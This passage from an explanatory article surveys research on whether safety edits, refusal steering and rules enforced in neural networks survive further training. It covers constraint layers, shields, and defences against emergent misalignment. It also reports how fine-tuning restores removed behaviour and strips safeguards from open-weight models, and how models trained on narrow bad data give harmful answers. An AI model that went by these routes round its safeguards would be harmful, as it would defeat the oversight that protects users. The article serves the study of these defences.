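where ⟨U, E⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of U and E and adding the results, and ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. If training had put every weight back, U would equal −E and the share would be 1. If U is perpendicular to E, the share is 0, however large U is.

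This share averaged 0.09 percent across the 20 training runs and never exceeded 0.79 percent. Glass and colleagues also found that the edited weights never regained more than 2 percent of their original strength along the steering direction. Runs in which more of this strength returned didn't show significantly more of the old behavior.

Training changed the weights along the steering direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but the pattern of these changes was almost perpendicular to the pattern the edit had removed (average cosine 0.071).

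### One hundred parallel paths

A behavior can return completely even when training reverses almost none of the edit. Suppose 100 parallel paths in a network each contribute 1 to an output y, and the model shows some behavior whenever y is above 99.5. If an editor sets one path's contribution to 0, y drops to 99 and the behavior stops.

Later training includes examples that call for an output of 100. The error is

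½(100 − y)²

Since y is a plain sum, the error changes at the same rate with every path's contribution, including the cut path's. Gradient descent therefore raises all 100 contributions equally. The sum is short by 1, so each contribution has to rise by 0.01.

| | Before the edit | After the edit | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut path | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Each of the other 99 paths | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
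| Output | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Behavior | Present | Absent | Present |

The behavior has fully returned, but the cut path has regained only 1 percent of its strength, and the formula for the reversed share also gives 1 percent. With 1,000 paths, the reversed share would be 0.1 percent. Training doesn't favor the cut path, because changing the other paths reduces the error just as well.

Real networks are more complicated than a sum, and Glass and colleagues did not trace the mechanism that brought the refusals back. The restored refusals may come from parts of the models that could already produce them, or from new parts formed in training. The researchers suspect that the original steering direction no longer controls these refusals, but they didn't test this either.

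Checking that an edit is still present after further training does not show that it still works. A program could confirm that the edit is more than 99 percent intact in all of these models, including SOLAR, which after supervised fine-tuning refused as often as it did before the edit. The locked threshold in CoExplain failed similarly, because it stayed in the tree but no longer determined its output.

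### Removed concepts that return in other neurons

Researchers had seen removed knowledge return by other routes before anyone tested embedded steering this way. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to find names in text, such as those of people and places. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero.

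In DistilBERT, this lowered the F1 score for finding names from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score rose to 0.915. The concept of a place had moved to neurons in earlier layers. Many of these neurons had previously responded to related concepts, and they now responded to a mixture of old and new ones.

This was a severe test because the retraining used the original task, so every labeled place name in the data trained the model to relearn the concept. The ranking also worked better in some models than in others. In DistilGPT2, removing the top-ranked half of the neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it to 0.219. The ranking had evidently missed many of the neurons that the task depended on, so the recovery in that model is weaker evidence of relearning.

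Later work found similar effects with less direct training. Bakman and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues in which language models regained removed knowledge after fine-tuning on data related, but not identical, to it. Further training may not be necessary. Glass and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues reporting that storing a model's weights with fewer digits can also restore removed knowledge. Embedded steering might have the same weakness, but Glass and colleagues didn't test for it.

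### Why tests before an update can't settle the question

Bakman and colleagues prove that no test based only on an edited model's outputs can determine in advance whether the edit will last, even with unlimited queries. For any rule forbidding a set of outputs and any update data, even harmless data unrelated to the rule, there can be two models that give the same output for every input, but only one of them still obeys the rule after a single training step.

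The reason is that outputs don't determine how a network will react to training. Take a network with two weights that computes

y = u·v·x

Model A has u = 1 and v = 1, and model B has u = 10 and v = 0.1. Both compute y = uvx = x, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Suppose the rule requires an output of at least 0.95 for x = 1, and a training example has a target of 0.9 for the same input, so the error is 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent subtracts 0.01 × 0.1 × v from u and 0.01 × 0.1 × u from v.

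| | u after one step | v after one step | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Model B | 9.9999 | 0.09 | 0.900 |

Training on the same example with the same step size barely changes model A but makes model B break the rule. In this small network, training on the example pushes the weights toward breaking the rule. Larger networks have enough spare weights that training on an unrelated example can also break it, and Bakman and colleagues prove that the number of forbidden outputs a single step can allow may grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

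The theorem shows that such models can exist. It doesn't show that ordinary editing often produces them, and the language models in the paper's experiments broke their rules after one update because the researchers had trained them to. Uddin and colleagues point out that their own theorem addresses a different problem, whether tests can show that an edit has worked in a model that no longer changes. A developer who relies on tests alone may therefore miss both an edit that hasn't worked and one that further training will undo.

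The theorem doesn't apply to methods that inspect the weights, and anyone can still run the update first and test the model afterwards. But a company that publishes a model's weights can't test every update that other people will make.

### What predicts the loss

An edit seems more likely to be lost when the training data includes examples that contradict it. The refusal edit, which the data contradicted, faded much more under supervised fine-tuning than the brevity edit did. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the share of contradicting examples, so it isn't clear how few are enough to weaken an edit. The two edits also differ in other ways, since the models could already refuse before the edit and may have needed little training to start again.

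Removing contradictory examples from the training data doesn't protect an edit either. "Apple" disappeared from the answers about Windows Mobile although the training text never mentioned the product. The type of data also mattered when nothing contradicted the edit. Wen and Zhang found that ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL lasted best when the further training used short factual statements in the same format as the edits, and much less well when it used web text, movie reviews or instructions. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of their runs with HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, instead of the commonsense questions. Fewer edits survived in five of the six runs, and the largest difference was 14 percentage points.

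In some models, edits survived less well when there were more of them. When MEMIT inserted 100, 1,000 and 10,000 facts into GPT-2 XL, the relative loss of editing success after LoRA was 27, 44 and 68 percent. In GPT-J it was 10, 15 and 31 percent. But Llama 2 lost about as much of AlphaEdit's success with 10,000 facts as with 1,000. If an organization adds rules one at a time, the hundredth may therefore not last as long as the first did when it was alone.

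The editing method may also matter. MALMEN's edits lasted best in Wen and Zhang's tests, but MALMEN changed the last six layers of each model, whereas ROME changed an early one. Nobody has compared the methods in the same layers, so MALMEN's advantage could come from the method or from the location of its edits.

Differences between models are just as large and harder to explain. Supervised fine-tuning undid 44 percent of the refusal edit in Llama 3 8B and all of it in SOLAR. Model size doesn't reliably predict how well edits last, since Llama 2 has slightly more parameters than GPT-J but lost far more edits to full fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's edits last because the matrices that hold them are larger, but a handful of models is too few to test that idea.

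Some features of an edit may help predict whether it will survive. Cheng and colleagues noticed that edits with common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", often survived, while those with rarer answers, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, often didn't, but they picked these examples by hand. They also compared 20 edits that survived with 20 that didn't in each of three models, and found that the surviving edits had changed the model's activations more when first made. An editor could measure this change before further training, but strengthening an edit to help it survive could also increase its side effects.

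## What makes an enforced rule last through training?

A rule is certain to survive further training if it doesn't depend on anything that training can change. A fixed calculation after the network's last layer can meet this condition, but an edited weight can't, because its effect depends on other weights that training can change.

### A final step that enforces the rule

Suppose a network sets the power of two heaters, y = (y₁, y₂) in kilowatts, and their shared circuit can carry 4 kilowatts. The rule is a·y ≤ b, with a = (1, 1) and b = 4. If the output breaks the rule, a final step replaces it with the nearest allowed output. The shortest way back runs along a, so the new output is y − ta, and t must be just large enough to reach the limit:

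a·(y − ta) = b, so t = (a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

If the output already obeys the rule, t is 0. One formula covers both cases:

y′ = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

For an output of (3, 2), the excess is 1 and ‖a‖² is 2, so each heater loses half a kilowatt and the result is (2.5, 1.5). In general,

a·y′ = a·y − max(0, a·y − b) = min(a·y, b) ≤ b

The weights determine y, but the inequality holds for every y. The rule therefore holds for every input whatever the weights, so training cannot break it. The locked threshold in CoExplain failed because training could add a test above it, but no step follows this one.

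Engineers call such a step a constraint layer. *Pinet* (2025) defines it for any convex set C(x) of allowed outputs, which can depend on the input x:

y′ = the point z in C(x) with the smallest ‖z − y‖²

For example, the heaters' limit could fall whenever another appliance is running. *CAffNet* (2026) proves that its layer always satisfies linear rules of this kind, and that a large enough network with the layer can still approximate any function that obeys them.

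Training with the layer in place can improve accuracy. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) models an industrial process for separating liquids, with nine outputs that must satisfy linear equations. The network with the layer satisfied the equations up to rounding error and predicted more accurately than an unconstrained network. A third network, trained with only a penalty for violations, still violated the equations.

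Most nonlinear rules have no simple formula for the nearest allowed output. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the output repeatedly, each time using a linear approximation of the rule near the current output. Under certain conditions, this brings the violation below any chosen tolerance.

A constraint layer can also keep training from using some information. The outputs (3, 2) and (30, 29) both become (2.5, 1.5), so they have the same error. Suppose the best setting is (1, 1). Training on this input can shift power from one heater to the other, but lowering the total from 5 to 4.9 doesn't change the layer's output. The result moves to (2, 2) and stays there unless training on other inputs lowers the total. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) argues that some applications need a different kind of layer to learn well.

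### Shields for agents

For an agent, the equivalent component is a shield, which replaces forbidden actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to carry out. The policy isn't part of this function, so retraining the policy can't weaken the shield.

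A classical shield blocks every action that could make a bad state unavoidable. If its model of the environment is right, no policy can reach a bad state, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

Many tasks carry unavoidable risk, so a rule may have to allow a small probability of failure. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then both guarantee the rule and never interfere with agents that already obey it. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always causes an accident, and the rule allows accidents with a probability of at most 0.5. An agent that takes the dangerous action in either room, but not both, obeys the rule. A shield that never interferes with such agents has to allow the dangerous action in both rooms, but an agent that takes it in both has an accident every time. The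 shield's decision can depend only on the room the agent entered, not on what the agent would have done in the other.

A common compromise is to judge each action by its own risk, but this doesn't guarantee a limit on overall risk because small risks add up. An agent that takes an independent 1 percent risk 20 times has an 18 percent chance of at least one failure. Heck and colleagues construct shields that do guarantee the overall limit, but these also block some safe policies.

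A shield can also protect the agent while it learns. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses a slippery grid that contains lava, and the shield specifies which actions are allowed at every training step. The shielded agents had few accidents. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. An agent trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the lava on its own, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

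### What the component has to see

These guarantees apply only to rules about quantities the component can observe. The final step can limit the heaters' power, but it can't keep the room below 25 degrees without a model of the room.

The observations also have to be accurate. If a faulty sensor reports a capacity of 4 kilowatts when the circuit can carry only 3, the output obeys the formula and still overloads the circuit. Some shields learn to estimate risk instead of using a known model, and the guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurate this estimate is. Further training that makes the estimate worse would therefore weaken the guarantee.

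Finally, the component has to stay in place, as does the hard version of Daly and colleagues' rule layer for loans. Anyone who has the network's weights can run the network without the final step.

Few safety rules for language models can be written as a computable limit on outputs, so researchers have tried to change what a model learns during training. This gives no guarantee, but it can work for behaviors that nobody can define exactly.

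### Adding an unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed preventing it with a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait such as malice. They add the vector for the unwanted trait during training and stop adding it afterwards.

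A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the training examples call for 4 units of malice in an activation that has none. If software adds s units during training, the weights only have to supply the rest:

learned amount = 4 − s

| Added during training | Learned by the weights, and left when steering stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 |
| −4 | 8 |

The last row shows that steering away from malice during training should make the result worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which steering away from the misaligned persona during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24 to 51 percent, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. The experiment used one model and one run per condition, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

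Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked it general questions. After the medical training, 19.75 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.17 percent when they had added a malice vector during training. Across the four datasets, the vector reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6 percent. It also reduced how often the model gave the bad medical advice it was trained on, from 51.73 to 29.67 percent of answers, so the vector interfered with part of what the data taught.

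The method failed in reinforcement learning. A smaller model answered 66.33 percent of mathematics questions correctly before training and 90.66 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. With the malice vector applied during training, it reached only 66 percent at low strength and 38.33 percent at high strength. One likely reason is that the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the vector was influencing those answers.

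Mixing 5 percent ordinary conversations into the training data didn't have this problem. Kaczér and colleagues chose conversations that an aligned model predicts much better than deliberately misaligned models do, and left out refusals. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3 percent. A simpler mix of randomly chosen conversations didn't impair the reinforcement learning.

Steering during training is less effective when a model is trained directly on examples of the unwanted trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers or made-up facts. Without steering, the models showed the trait in 89 to 100 percent of cases. At the highest steering strength, they still showed it in 28 to 95 percent, depending on the model and trait.

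The steering also changed how the models handled harmful requests, although their general knowledge scores barely moved. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the vector for made-up facts cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, but fine-tuning on made-up facts had probably already damaged the model's refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the sycophancy vector raised the success rate from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Each result comes from a single run.

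Good results on general questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that some common remedies leave the bad behavior in place for prompts that resemble the training data. The paper doesn't test persona vectors, but anyone who uses them should include such prompts in their tests.

### Removing or penalizing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, projects a concept's direction d out of the activations while the model trains. If a training step adds ε units of d to an activation, the projection subtracts them, so the result and the error stay the same. Strengthening the concept at that point in the network therefore doesn't reduce the error, just as lowering the heaters' total didn't. When training ends, the developer stops removing the direction.

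According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. But it required a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret its features. The paper recommends a simpler remedy, stopping fine-tuning early, which needs no access to the model's activations.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice and looked for sparse autoencoder features that had changed. They kept 20 features that could make the original model misaligned when they steered it one way and repair the misaligned model when they steered it the other way. They then trained the original model again with the loss

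L = L_data + λ Σ max(0, z − z_original)²

where z is a feature's current value and z_original its value in an untouched copy of the model. (For features that fall as the model becomes misaligned, the sign is reversed.) The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature in the harmful direction.

The same 20 features worked for bad advice or insecure code in six fields. On average, emergent misalignment fell by 93 percent, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4 percent. The method balanced preventing misalignment with learning the task better than adding a persona vector did.

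These results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the penalized one, so the bypass didn't require changes to later layers. A new search found other features in the same layer that could now produce the behavior. Training had produced the behavior by another route, as it had with refusals in Glass and colleagues' edited models. Penalizing the other features as well kept misalignment lower.

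### Training a model to resist removal

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then fine-tune away the safeguards. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many ways to train a model so that this fails. Several of them simulate the attack:

L(θ) = L_ordinary(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ′ denotes the weights θ after a short simulated attack, and R penalizes an outcome the developer doesn't want. Booster penalizes the progress that one simulated step makes toward harmful answers. CTRAP tries to make the attacked model useless by training it so that after such a step it produces an error message in ordinary conversations. Other methods disturb the model's activations or weights while training it to keep refusing.

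In every case the developer prepares for a limited attack, but the attacker decides how long to train. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of these defenses on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful answers for three passes, at three learning rates. A judge then scored the models' answers to new harmful requests from 0 to 1 for usefulness.

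All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

A method called VAA withstood the attack on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But even before the attack, the defended model answered only 42.5 percent of general test questions correctly, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether the defense would withstand a longer attack.

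A broader test found no durable defense either. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth, since an attacker has little use for a model that has lost its abilities. In the worst case, harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for every model.

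One of the better defenses, TAR, reduced the worst-case harmfulness of Llama 3 8B by 0.12. Even before any attack, however, the defended model scored about 18 percent on the knowledge test instead of 45. (Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format.)

These defenses may still help against weaker threats. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data, and tuned the defenses against it, Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen 3 8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This limited attack is more like fine-tuning by a customer whose data contain a few bad examples than an attempt by a determined attacker. Against the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defense in this comparison.

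### Distilling an edited model into a fresh one

Instead of protecting the edited weights, a developer can replace them through distillation, which trains a second model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the edited model (the teacher). If the teacher no longer shows a skill, its outputs can't teach that skill to a student that starts from random weights.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small language models, one trained on English and Korean and another only on English. The team trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs matched almost perfectly. But when both were then trained on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new model trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model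 did. This is a practical example of Bakman and colleagues' proof that models with the same outputs can react differently to training.

The team then removed Korean from the bilingual model with ordinary editing methods and distilled the edited model into a fresh student. The student again relearned Korean more slowly than the edited model did. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction.

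Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the edited model:

new weight = (1 − α) × edited weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a random number of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. The copy then relearns its useful skills from the edited model. A larger α destroys more of the removed skill but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning the removed skill as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and required 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

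The results on a larger model were less clear. The team removed knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma 2 2B. Distillation slowed relearning, but the score on a general knowledge test was 4.88 percent lower on average, and other methods struck a similar balance between slowing relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, using only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

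Distillation keeps an attacker from building on remnants of a removed skill, but the student can still learn the skill from new examples. Distillation also works better for removing a skill than for adding a rule. A student can copy its teacher's refusals, but later fine-tuning can presumably remove them because they are ordinary trained behavior.

### Checking again after every training run

Instead of trying to make an edit permanent, a developer can plan for training to undo it. After each training run, the developer checks the rule, repairs the model if it fails, and checks again. If no version passes, the old one stays in use. If the check is sound and the first version passes, every released version meets the rule, however the training went. FORGE does something similar with single edits, undoing an edit if the rewritten text fails its check. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic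 Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) applies the same principle to shields, replacing the current shield only after a new one passes a certification test.

The time and memory required depend mostly on the check. Reading three scores in the loan model takes seconds, while the verifier for cart-pole trees often ran out of memory. No sound check exists for a rule about open-ended text, and repeating the tests gives new evidence about each version but no guarantee.

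Repairs often take little computing time. Kaczér and colleagues, for example, needed less than one GPU-hour to compute a persona vector. The side effects of repairs may be a bigger drawback. Repairs such as WARP's reduce accuracy on ordinary text, and repairing the model again might reduce it further.

For steering, Glass and colleagues recommend applying the vector while the model runs, if the developer controls the software, and recomputing it after each fine-tuning. The old vector may still partly work. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. An honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2 percent with one steering method and 20.8 percent with another. The model's score on an honesty test rose above its original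 level, so the vector evidently still represented honesty, but a developer who tested only for honesty would have missed that a fifth of the answers were still misaligned.

### Who can enforce a rule once the weights are public?

| Method | What it guarantees | What it protects against | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint layer | The rule, for every input and all weights | Any training, if the layer stays in place | None in one test, where accuracy rose |
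| Shield | No bad state, or a limited risk of one, if its model of the environment is right | Any training, if the shield stays in place | Can block safe behavior if the rule allows some risk |
| Persona vector during training | Nothing (96.6% less emergent misalignment in one study) | Side effects of the developer's own fine-tuning | Little on ordinary tasks, but severe in reinforcement learning |
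| Removing or penalizing a concept | Nothing (90 to 93% less in tests) | The same, for short training | About 4% on the training task with the penalty |
| Removal-resistant training | Nothing | Weak or careless fine-tuning | Sometimes more than half the score on a knowledge test |
| Distillation | Nothing | Quick relearning of a removed skill | 4.88% on a knowledge test, plus heavy computation |
| Checking before each release | As much as the check proves, for each released version | Any training before a release the developer controls | None from the check, some from repeated repairs |

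A company that keeps its weights private can use every method in the table. When it offers fine-tuning to customers, it can mix safe examples into their data and refuse to run any model that fails the check.

A developer who publishes the weights gives up this control. Hossain and colleagues point out that methods applied during or after fine-tuning work only if someone controls that stage, and after publication each user does. The developer can still publish the specification, the checking program and the test prompts with the model, so that a hospital that wants to keep the rule can repeat the check after its own training, as Glass and colleagues suggest for steered models. Someone who wants to break the rule will skip the check and delete any constraint layer. Distillation before release can still slow that person down if the rule concerns a skill the model no longer has.
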